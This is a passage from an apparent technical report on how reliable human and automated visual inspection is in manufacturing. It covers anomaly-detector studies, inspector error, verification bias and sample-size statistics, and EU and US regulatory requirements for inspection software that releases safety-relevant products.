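Some of the errors came from borderline chips. When Schoonard and colleagues left out 27 of these from the 990 chips in the test, the share of flawed chips missed fell to 16.5%. The rejection rules were also hard to apply. One rule was based on how much of a solder bump's volume was missing, but people judged the bump's diameter. A bump that is 20% smaller in every direction has lost 49% of its volume. In a small side test with photographs of borderline bumps, people accepted 86% of the chips they should have rejected.

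*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* tested 82 inspectors on 140 parts used in nuclear weapons. They caught 85% of the defective parts, more than the chip inspectors did, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. If good and defective parts had normally distributed scores with equal spread, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the chip inspectors. The weapons-part inspectors therefore caught more defects because they were more willing to reject parts. Their lower AUROC does not mean that they were less skilled, because the two groups inspected different parts.

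### Fatigue, disagreement and rare defects

See, Drury and colleagues report in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that error rates of 20% to 30% are typical of complex inspection tasks, and that misses are much more common than false alarms. They recommend at most two hours of continuous inspection, because attention declines. A contributor to Quality Magazine recalls that during a submarine repair with 12-hour shifts, about half the X-ray film readings made between midnight and 5 a.m. were wrong. This account is anecdotal, and Schoonard and colleagues found no decline in accuracy within half-day sessions.

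More time per part may not help much either. In the chip study, a sixfold difference in speed changed accuracy by less than a factor of two. Inspectors who saw the same chip again usually gave the same verdict, so a second look by the same person corrects few mistakes. Different inspectors agreed with each other somewhat less often.

A second inspector may not correct many of the first inspector's mistakes. Preliminary results in *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) suggested that a second inspector could improve accuracy by re-examining parts the first was unsure about, but the final analysis found this neither effective nor efficient. One possible reason is that the second inspector doesn't see the parts that the first misjudged with confidence.

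People also miss more defects when defects are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who rarely see a target in effect raise their threshold for reporting one, so both their detection rate and their false alarms fall. They also look at fewer objects before they give up.

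Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

The inspectors in the 1973 study may have done better than they would on a line where 0.01% of parts are defective, because 18% of the chips they inspected were flawed. Drury considers human detection ineffective at defect rates around one in a million.

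### People who work with an automated inspector

Inspection software can increase the share of defective parts among those people review, but often not enough to keep reviewers from missing them. In the earlier example of a million parts, 100 of them defective, with a detection rate of 98% and a false-reject rate of 1%, about 1% of the rejects are defective, the same share as in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of the 98 defective parts among the rejects, they would release 29 of them. With the two that the software missed, 31 would escape. A reviewer with more time and a heatmap may do better than a laboratory volunteer, but the problem also occurs in factories, as it did when operators cleared gearbox circuit boards that had been correctly flagged.

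People can still add judgment that the software lacks. In *Human and machine performance in an inspection task*, Drury and Sinclair (1983) had inspectors and a prototype machine examine the same 162 metal cylinders. The inspectors did significantly better, because the machine located most faults but was less consistent at deciding which were acceptable. This result doesn't show how accurate current software is, but one-class detectors have the same difficulty when they flag harmless water stains.

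That experiment compared people with a machine but did not test them together. See and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which combinations of people, sensors and computers typically did better than any of them alone. However, *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001) found that people who had to both search and decide often fell back on a simple rule, such as accepting or rejecting every potential defect they found. A reviewer who followed such a rule would either pass every item the software flagged or reject them all, which is no better than using the software alone.

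Reviewers can also trust the software too much when it passes a part. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor, whose attention is more likely to lapse. GE Aerospace describes a robot that inspects engine parts while the worker does another job and later reviews the results on a screen. This description doesn't show how many of the robot's mistakes the worker catches.

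A factory could measure inspectors' over-reliance on the software by giving them defective parts that the software passed and showing its verdict to only one group. If inspectors caught 80% of 30 such parts without the verdict but only 40% when they saw "pass", the number of defective parts that escaped would rise from 6 to 18.

Staff could also mix known defective parts into the rejects. This would show how many of those parts the reviewers release, and the reviewers would see defects more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines a similar approach for visual search in general.

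### Seals on sterile medical packaging

*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran, 2025) provides some of the most detailed results for one-class inspection of a safety-relevant product. The study used about 1,200 images of packaging seals taken under factory conditions. The software finds the seal, crops the image to it, and rebuilds the crop with an autoencoder trained on good seals. The anomaly score rises as the rebuilt image differs more from the original crop in brightness, contrast and structure.

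The researchers compared two ways to set the threshold. One uses only good images and places the threshold two standard deviations above their mean score. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this would reject 2.3% of good seals. The other uses labelled defects and picks the threshold with the highest accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly.

The paper reports accuracy and precision (the share of rejects that are defective) but not false-reject rates. The false-reject rates below assume a test set of 180 good and 180 defective images, which is consistent with the paper's figures. The last two rows apply the results to a million seals, 100 of them defective.

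| | Threshold from good images | Threshold from labelled defects |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| False-reject rate | 17.8% | 6.1% |
| Defective seals that escape | 2 | 8 |
| Good seals rejected | about 178,000 | about 61,000 |

When it had no labelled defects, the software rejected nearly eight times as many good seals as the 2.3% that a normal distribution predicts. For an arbitrary distribution, the two-standard-deviation rule guarantees only that at most 1/(1 + 2²), or 20%, of scores lie that far above the mean. The test images may also have differed from those used to set the threshold. A threshold based on ranks would not require normally distributed scores, but it would still require good images that are exchangeable with new ones.

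With labelled defects, the system rejected fewer good seals but missed more than four times as many defective ones. This happened because the threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy, which counts both errors equally. Half the test images were defective, but if only 100 seals per million were defective, software that accepted every seal would be 99.99% accurate. A manufacturer that has labelled defects should therefore use them to limit misses.

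The 98.3% detection rate comes from three misses in 180 images of defects. If the images are independent examples of the factory's defects, the detection rate is at least 95.7% with 95% confidence. The result covers only defects on the seal, because the software crops out everything else. The test also used collected images, so it does not show how many defects were missed on a running line.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose a second score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, to detect gradual changes in production. Its accuracy is hard to judge, since the paper gives 0.722, 0.836 and 0.875 in different places.

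The main method did much worse on the zippers in MVTec AD. Its best balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of good parts accepted) was 0.742, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Reflective steel sleeves

In *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line* (Ashraf, 2026), SimpleNet ranked zippers from the MVTec AD benchmark perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, and scored at least 0.999 on two other products from the benchmark. With the same settings, it scored 0.53 on small steel sleeves from a real inspection task, which is close to guessing.

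Ashraf photographed the sleeves with an inexpensive webcam under a ring light. The reflections change when a sleeve lies at a slightly different angle, and the average defect covers only 0.08% of the image. Some good sleeves had faint scratches within tolerance, so the software had learned to accept marks that resemble defects.

Changing the training and the smoothing of the anomaly map raised the AUROC to 0.80. Ashraf estimates that the software then detected 88% of scratches but only 68% of dents and 38% of discolorations. These defects are mostly cosmetic, but the factory rejects sleeves that have them.

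The test had 53 defective sleeves and only ten good ones. Even if the software had accepted all ten, the false-reject rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Ashraf also compared training options on the same images, so the 0.80 may be too high. In an early version of the test, the test set mistakenly included some training images, which raised the AUROC substantially.

### Injectable drugs

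Drug manufacturers have long used the Knapp method to compare inspection machines with people. Gassenbauer (2025) describes it in *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection*. A panel of qualified inspectors examines every container in a test set many times, and a container's probability of detection is the share of inspections in which they reject it. Containers that people reject more than 70% of the time form the *reject zone*, and an automated system should reject at least as large a share of these as people do.

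Under this method, inspecting every container is not expected to find every defect. A person inspecting by eye has only about a 4% chance of detecting a particle 50 micrometres wide in a 10 ml vial of clear liquid. The comparison also favours defects that people can see, because a container enters the reject zone only if people usually reject it, so a machine can match human inspectors and still miss the same faint particles.

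In a 2023 survey with 172 responses, about half the manufacturing sites still used manual inspection for particles and containers, and 57% planned to move to automated inspection. Leading equipment makers already sell machines with AI software. None of this is evidence of the machines' error rates.

Manufacturers inspect every container, then reinspect a random sample of those they accepted. Human inspectors usually do the second inspection because they notice new or unexpected defects more readily than machines do.

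### Cameras at GE Appliances

Public accounts of working systems often consist of what companies say about them. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports on a GE Appliances plant in Georgia where AI-powered cameras monitor the assembly lines. If a camera detects an anomaly such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music. The company estimates that it saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year for each percentage point of improvement in a manufacturing performance measure.

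That saving comes from the company's wider use of data, including predictions of machine failures, so it is not due to the cameras alone. NPR gives no detection or false-reject rate and does not describe the cameras as one-class systems.

The company also says that stopping a line costs $300 to $500 a minute. If a line made 1,000 ovens a day and 1% of them caused a false alarm that stopped the line for two minutes, the stops would cost $6,000 to $10,000 a day, which would give the factory a strong reason to raise the threshold.

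### Why factory records understate misses

If a factory re-examines only rejected parts, it won't discover that a defective part passed unless a later test, a complaint or a recall reveals it. Statisticians call the resulting error in estimates of the inspection's accuracy *verification bias*.

If the software catches 70 of 100 defective parts and customers report 3 of the 30 that escape, the factory knows of only 73 defective parts. It would calculate a detection rate of 96% (70 of 73), when the true rate is 70%. The calculated rate is even higher for recent production, because some defects take months to cause problems. Other defects are never discovered, for example if nobody traces a patient's infection to a hole in a package.

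Re-inspecting a random sample of passed parts corrects this bias. If staff find *k* defective parts in a sample of *m* from *M* passed parts, they can estimate the number of escapes as

*E* = *M* × *k*/*m*

If *T* is the number of defective parts among the rejects, the estimated detection rate is *T*/(*T* + *E*). In the example of a million parts with a 1% false-reject rate and a 70% detection rate, about 990,000 parts pass. If a sample of 100,000 of these contains three defective parts, the estimate is about 30 escapes, which gives the correct detection rate of 70%. But because the estimate is based on only three defective parts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 45% to 92%.

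The re-inspection also has to be better than the original one. If it catches only three quarters of the defects in the sample, staff have to divide the estimated number of escapes by 0.75. This correction can't account for types of defect that the re-inspection cannot detect, such as internal cracks when it uses photographs.

Demonstrating a low escape rate requires a very large sample. The table shows how many passed parts staff must examine, finding no defects, to support each claim with 95% confidence. The last column assumes ten seconds per part, the standard time for manual inspection of injectable drugs.

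| Claimed limit on defective parts among those passed | Parts to re-inspect | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ppm | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| 100 ppm | 29,956 | 83 hours |
| 10 ppm | about 300,000 | 830 hours |
| 1 ppm | about 3 million | 8,300 hours |

With a 98% detection rate, inspection would miss two defective parts in the same million, or about 2 ppm of the parts passed. A sample of 1,250 passed parts with no defects supports an upper limit of only about 2,400 ppm. Supporting a limit of 2 ppm would take 1.5 million such parts, more than the line has made.

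Staff can find more escapes with the same effort if they focus on parts that score just below the threshold. Suppose they examine the 10,000 passed parts with the highest scores and a random 1% of the rest, nearly 20,000 parts in all. If 25 of the 30 escapes are in the high-scoring group, staff will examine all 25, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain fewer than one on average. To estimate the total number of escapes, they count each one found in the high-scoring group once and each one found in the random sample 100 times.

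They cannot skip the random 1%, because defects such as two red connectors can have very low scores. Even so, that 1% has a 95% chance of containing none of the other five escapes. For defect types the factory already knows, a trial with known defective parts needs far fewer inspections.

### What recalls can reveal

Visible particles accounted for 33% of the US Food and Drug Administration's recall notices for sterile injectable drugs between 2017 and 2021, according to Gassenbauer. Since manufacturers are supposed to inspect every container, many of these particles probably got past an inspection, although some can form afterwards. The figure does not separate manual from automated inspection, so it cannot show whether machines let through more particles than people do.

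To blame one-class software for a recall, investigators would need to know that the software inspected the part, that the defect was already present, and that the part scored below the threshold. They could check this only if the factory had kept the image, the score and the software version. Without these records, the public may learn only that a batch was contaminated or a seal was badly fitted.

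A lack of published injury cases would be weak evidence that one-class inspection is safe. Suppose 20 factories use it and each lets 30 defective parts escape in a year. If one escape in 100 injures someone, there are six injuries. If investigators publicly trace one injury in ten to the inspection software, there is a 53% chance that no case appears that year.

An absence of reported failures would be more informative if regulators knew how many products such systems had released and could rely on manufacturers to report failures. Regulators could then rule out frequent, serious harm, but they could not establish a detection rate, because a factory that makes very few defective parts can cause few injuries even if its software misses most of the defective parts.

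## Rules for inspection software and the case for releasing products

Before a manufacturer can use software to release products whose defects may injure people, it has to convince a regulator, a certification body or a customer that the software works. None of the main rules sets a minimum detection rate, so the manufacturer has to propose one for its own product and defend it with evidence.

### The draft rules for medicines

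Companies that make medicines for the EU have to follow its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). In July 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, published *Annex 22*, a draft annex on artificial intelligence. It covers machine-learning models whose use directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which includes models used to decide which vials leave the line.

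| Draft requirement | What it would mean for one-class inspection |
|---|---|
| The model does not learn during use | PatchCore with a fixed memory bank qualifies. A system that keeps adding recently accepted parts to its bank does not |
| The same input always gives the same output | Most standard methods can comply. The draft excludes large language models from critical uses altogether |
| The test data include every subgroup, in adequate numbers | Each type and severity of defect may need its own test parts |
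| Developers have not used the test data | New photographs of a vial from the training set generally do not count as test data |
| The manufacturer fully justifies any computer-generated test data | Simulated defects are a poor substitute for real ones |
| Staff monitor performance and drift in the input data | The factory has to track its images as well as its rejects |

The number of samples tested has to give "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft does not define this term. One manufacturer could test 29 vials for each type of defect and another could test 299, and both could call their numbers adequate.

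The draft also lists accuracy as a suitable measure of performance, but it is a poor one for rare defects. In the packaging-seal study, the threshold with the highest accuracy let through more defective seals. Reviewers are also supposed to use heatmaps to check that the model relies on relevant features, but a heatmap that is always brightest in the centre could pass this check if the defects are usually there.

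EU law requires a named expert, the Qualified Person, to certify every batch of medicine before sale. Inspection software can remove vials from a batch, but the Qualified Person still decides whether to release the batch, relying partly on the software's results.

### Matching the inspectors it replaces

Under the draft, the model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. For sterile medicines, Annex 1 of the GMP guidelines already requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection. It also requires staff to test the equipment with representative defects before each batch and at intervals during it.

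To comply, a factory has to know how well its inspectors perform. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. They would have to measure it before replacing the inspectors, for example by mixing known defective vials into normal production.

A single comparison can hide a dangerous loss. Suppose a test set has 90 scratched vials and 10 cracked ones, and only the cracks can harm a patient.

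| | Scratched vials caught | Cracked vials caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | 72 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 81 |
| Software | 86 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 88 |

The software catches more defective vials overall, but it passes eight of the ten cracked vials, while human inspectors pass only one. Testing under the draft would reveal this if the manufacturer treated cracks as a separate subgroup. Ten cracked vials are enough to detect a gap this large, but far too few to show that two inspection methods are equally good.

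Matching the inspectors is also a low standard if they perform badly. The chip inspectors in the 1973 study missed 23% of flawed chips, so software with the same miss rate would have met that standard.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

The draft suggests that the manufacturer consider having a model report "undecided" when its confidence in a result is very low. An anomaly detector can do this with two thresholds. In the earlier example, a single threshold of 2.33 rejects 1% of good parts and misses 5% of defective ones. If the line sends parts scoring between 1.28 and 2.33 to a person, the software by itself passes only 0.3% of the defective parts.

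If 100 of a million parts were defective, however, the reviewers would receive about 90,000 good parts and four defective ones. Checking them at ten seconds each would take 250 hours, and people searching for something this rare often miss it.

An undecided band also catches only defects that raise the score. The part with two red connectors scores 0, so the software passes it just as it would a perfect part. Drapeau makes the same objection to generative models, since an "undecided" result is useful only if the system can identify the cases it cannot judge reliably.

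If a person makes the final decision, the draft allows the manufacturer to test the model less. The manufacturer must then train the reviewers, monitor their consistency as in any manual process, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the reviewers may have to check every output.

Checking every output may still not be enough. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, gives a consultant's account of a client's tool for grading manufacturing incidents. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site, where it graded every incident as low or medium risk although some should have been high. Staff approved each grade because it looked plausible, and nobody noticed the pattern until someone compared several months of results. People who review an inspection system's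 decisions one part at a time could miss a similar pattern.

### Where the medicines draft stands

EMA (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November. Drapeau notes that EMA's working group planned to send the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, so publication could come later.

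The exclusion of generative and adaptive models may change. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about ways to control such models. EMA asked experts how to test a model that keeps adapting, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. If the final text allows these models, manufacturers could use a vision-language model to inspect vials. They would still have to deal with a vendor that can change the model without notice, and with training data that may include the test images.

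### Is inspection software a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, covering matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system connected with a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product.
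- The law requires a third party to assess that product before sale.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues, who built the detector for packaging seals, treat the inspection of Class III medical devices as high-risk. Devices in Class III, the EU's highest risk class, always require third-party assessment, so the dispute is about whether the inspection software is a safety component of the device.

A missed hole in a seal can lead to a patient's infection, which supports their reading. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly count false negatives as failures. Both texts exclude quality control only where it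 concerns aspects unrelated to safety, which suggests that quality control for safety could be included.

But the definition begins with "a component of a product", and the draft guidelines describe a safety component as part of the regulated product, or intended to be part of it. The inspection camera stays in the factory when the device leaves. Software that uses a camera in a lift to check the lift's cables for wear has a safety function in that lift, but the same software in a cable factory is not part of any lift. The guidelines' examples of safety components include software that stops a robot when someone approaches and software that closes lift doors, but none inspects finished goods in a factory.

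Factory inspection software is therefore probably not a safety component of the products it inspects. The exclusion of quality control unrelated to safety does not change this, because even software that checks for defects that affect safety must be a component of the product to meet the definition.

The inspection machine is a regulated product too. Software that stops its gripper when a hand comes near would be a safety component because it protects people around the machine. Software that looks for defective vials protects patients, but the guidelines link failures to the hazards of the product in question, which here is the machine. A lawyer could still argue that a failure of the inspection software endangers someone.

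The July amendment also moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the gap this leaves until then and warn that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

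None of this is settled. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment, although the new definition of a safety function closely follows the draft's wording. The final version was due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but had not appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

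The requirement for third-party assessment may also be in dispute for products other than medical devices. Some laws let manufacturers that follow official standards assess their own products. The draft guidelines still count these products as requiring third-party assessment, a reading that Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* calls expansive.

The high-risk requirements for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, so manufacturers have some time to prepare. If a supplier has sold at least one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. By October 2026, only one of the official standards for meeting the requirements had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

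The classification decides which procedures a supplier has to follow, but has no effect on how many defective seals get through. Even if the Act does not apply, medical-device law makes the manufacturer responsible for the seal.

### Medical devices in the United States

US rules for medical devices regulate inspection software as part of the production process, so manufacturers don't need to settle whether it belongs to the product. Since February 2026, these rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Manufacturers must validate production software for its intended use before relying on it and, where appropriate, after changes. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

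The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on such software in 2025. The guidance gives, as one example of high risk, software that inspects products or decides whether they are acceptable with little or no human review. A system that releases sterile packages by itself fits this description closely.

ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate a production process when later inspection cannot verify its result, and it has specific requirements for sterile packaging. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its sealing machine makes sound seals, however good its inspection camera is.

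The manufacturer also remains responsible for what its software produces. Drapeau reports that the FDA sent a drug company a warning letter in April 2026 for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by the company's quality unit.

### Cars, aircraft and food

Carmakers usually require their suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, a quality standard under which factories have to study statistically how much their inspection results vary. Under a widely used industry manual, an inspector is acceptable if they miss no more than 2% of bad parts and reject no more than 5% of good ones. In the manual's standard example, three people each inspect 50 parts three times. If half of the parts are defective, even a perfect result shows only that the detection rate is at least 89%, with 95% confidence, because the repeated inspections cover the same 25 defective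 parts.

IATF 16949 is more useful on what happens after installation. A factory that uses a device to automatically prevent or catch errors must test it with real or simulated failures, control the parts used in these tests, and have a plan for when the device fails.

US rules for the most critical rotating parts of aircraft engines in effect assume that inspection will miss some flaws. The engine maker has to assess how well a part tolerates flaws from its material, manufacture and use, which requires knowing how the probability of detecting a flaw depends on its size. A single detection rate for an anomaly detector across all cracks would not show this. In the EU, the July amendment also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

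Food companies have to identify hazards and control them. If an X-ray check is critical for safety, EU rules require the company to set limits for it, monitor it, decide in advance what to do when it fails, and verify that it works. The FDA gives a size range for one kind of hazard, hard or sharp objects 7 to 25 mm long in ready-to-eat food. It also considers smaller objects when the food is for vulnerable groups such as infants. A company can test its inspection system by placing glass splinters of these sizes in different parts of the product, including places where the food obscures them.

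### A case for release

Suppose a manufacturer wants software to release sterile pouches without human inspection. Of a million pouches, 100 have a defect that could let microbes in. Sixty have a visible gap in the seal, 20 have a seal that looks normal but is too weak to survive transport, and 20 have a pinhole in the film, outside the area the software examines. The software catches 98% of the gaps and rejects 1% of pouches that look good.

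About 41 defective pouches escape, one of them with a gap in the seal. Even if the software caught every gap, about 40 would still escape.

Other measures would help far more. Weak seals often result from too little heat, pressure or time, so sensors on the sealing machine can stop production when one of these leaves its permitted range. Staff can pull sample seals apart to confirm that the range is right. If the pouch is made of airtight film, a leak test can find pinholes. If the sensors prevent 90% of the weak seals and the leak test catches 95% of the pinholes, about four defective pouches escape.

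The manufacturer's argument for release consists of several claims, and most of them need evidence that a one-class method cannot provide.

| Claim | What a standard one-class method provides | What else the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| These defects are dangerous, and this many escapes are acceptable | Nothing | An analysis of how the product can fail and whom it can hurt |
| Each of these defects shows in the image | Nothing | Images of parts whose defects another method has confirmed |
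| The software detects a stated share of each type | A score and a threshold to test | A trial with known defective parts |
| It rejects at most a stated share of good parts | A guarantee, while production stays the same | Representative good parts for calibration |
| Both rates hold under stated conditions | Some tolerance of change, depending on the method | Trials at the limits of those conditions |
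| Staff will notice if the rates get worse | A warning when the scores of good parts drift | Known defective parts, camera checks and audits of accepted parts |
| Affected products will not reach users | Images and scores that help to trace them | Stock on hold, a different inspection and a recall plan |

The claim about false rejects is the only one that the method can support with good parts alone.

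**Which defects matter.** If one in 20 escaped pouches caused an infection, four escapes per million would mean roughly one infection for every five million pouches. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the infection is, what the device does for patients and what further protection would cost, so statistics cannot determine it. The list of dangerous defects will also never be complete, so the manufacturer needs safeguards, such as strict control of changes to materials and tools, against types it has not thought of.

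Engineers should examine the image that the detector receives, after any shrinking and cropping, as well as the original photograph. If people cannot find a defect in that image even when they know where it is, the manufacturer should assume that the software will miss it until a trial shows otherwise. No trial is needed to show that the software will miss the weak seals and the pinholes, so the argument for release has to rely on other controls for those defects.

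An upper limit on the number of defective products that pass inspection depends on both the defect rate and the detection rate. If at most 100 pouches per million have a gap and the software detects at least 98% of gaps, at most two pouches per million pass inspection with a gap. If the manufacturer has shown each of these limits with 95% confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90%.

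If a manufacturer makes ten separate claims, each at 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all ten are true is only 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the manufacturer needs 99.5% confidence in each. Showing a 99% detection rate then requires the software to detect 528 defective parts of each type without a miss, instead of 299. Few manufacturers could collect that many, which is a good reason to prevent a dangerous type of defect or test for it physically.

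A detection rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured, such as perfect lighting. The manufacturer has to state how far brightness, focus, position and material may vary, then test the defective parts at those limits. The limits need to be tested in combination, because a slightly dim lamp and a slightly out-of-focus lens may each be harmless but together hide a scratch. Two limits for each of the four factors give 16 combinations. The same defective parts can be used for all 16, but each combination needs new photographs. Some problems, such as glare at one particular angle, occur between the limits, so engineers should also test a few conditions in the middle.

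### What a second inspection adds

A second inspection can compensate for a modest detection rate, but only for defects that it can detect and the first cannot. Suppose two inspections each miss 5% of defects, and the line rejects a part if either flags it. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25% of defects (5% of 5%).

Now suppose 3% of defects are invisible to both. Each inspection still misses 5% in all, made up of this 3% and another 2% that it happens to overlook. The share that both miss is

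*s* + (*m*₁ − *s*)(*m*₂ − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the share invisible to both and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates. With *s* at 3% and both miss rates at 5%, the result is 3.04%, about twelve times as many escapes as the independent calculation predicts.

The rule for combining the two verdicts matters just as much. The table assumes that each inspection rejects 1% of good parts, independently of the other.

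| Arrangement | Defects that escape | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 5% | 1% |
| Reject if either flags the part, misses independent | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Reject if either flags the part, 3% of defects invisible to both | 3.04% | 1.99% |
| Reject only if both flag the part, misses independent | 9.75% | 0.01% |

The last arrangement, in which a person reviews only the parts that the software flags, is common in factories. It nearly eliminates false rejects but almost doubles the escapes, so a manufacturer is wrong to call the reviewer a second safety check.

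Two detectors, such as PatchCore and EfficientAD, will both miss a defect that is not visible in the photograph they examine. Detectors that rely on the same pretrained network may also overlook the same faint scratches. A second camera at another angle helps detect scratches that are visible only in certain light, but detecting an internal crack still requires X-rays.

The manufacturer can measure how often both inspections miss the same defective part by running them on the same set of known defective parts. If the true joint miss rate is 3.04%, a trial with 100 parts has a 95% chance of including at least one that both miss. At a joint miss rate of 0.25%, the chance is only 22%. A 100-part trial can therefore often reveal a high joint miss rate, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is 0.25% or less requires testing 1,197 defective parts without a joint miss.

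As in a trial of a single system, the factory cannot collect these parts from the inspections' own rejects. It also cannot rely on those rejects to estimate how many defects both inspections missed. A popular method for estimating the total number of defects, which biologists use to count animals, multiplies the number one inspection found by the number the other found, then divides by the number both found.

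Suppose there are 10,000 defective parts, of which 300 are invisible to both inspections. Each inspection finds 9,500, including 9,304 that both find. The estimate is 9,500 × 9,500 / 9,304, or about 9,700 defective parts. Together the inspections find 9,696, so the factory would conclude that only four had escaped. The true number is 304, which the method underestimates because it assumes the inspections are independent and so leaves out every defect that neither can detect.

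Both inspections can also fail at the same time. A new supplier's rough finish may hide scratches from both the camera and a human inspector, and a power fault may stop two machines at once. A combined detection rate therefore needs its own stated conditions and regular tests, even if each inspection already has them.

### When the rates no longer hold

The plan for a failure has to cover who stops the line, which products they hold and how they reinspect them. The plan works only if the products are still in the factory, so the manufacturer should hold each batch until the system has passed its next test with known defective parts.

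The plan also has to cover a rise in the defect rate, because software that catches the same share of defects will then let more through. At 10,000 parts a day and a defect rate of 100 ppm, staff should find about one truly defective part among the rejects each day. Six or more in one day would happen by chance less than once in a thousand days, so the factory could hold that day's production until someone finds the cause. This limit does not protect against defects that the software cannot detect.

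Engineers should also program the line to hold any part without a valid score. EfficientAD's division by zero, which produced undefined scores, would then stop production instead of passing every part.

When the inspection software is out of use, the factory needs another way to inspect or has to stop shipping. Inspecting 10,000 parts by eye at ten seconds each takes nearly 28 hours, or a day's work for about four people. A manufacturer that has let its inspectors go would have to find and qualify new ones before it could ship.
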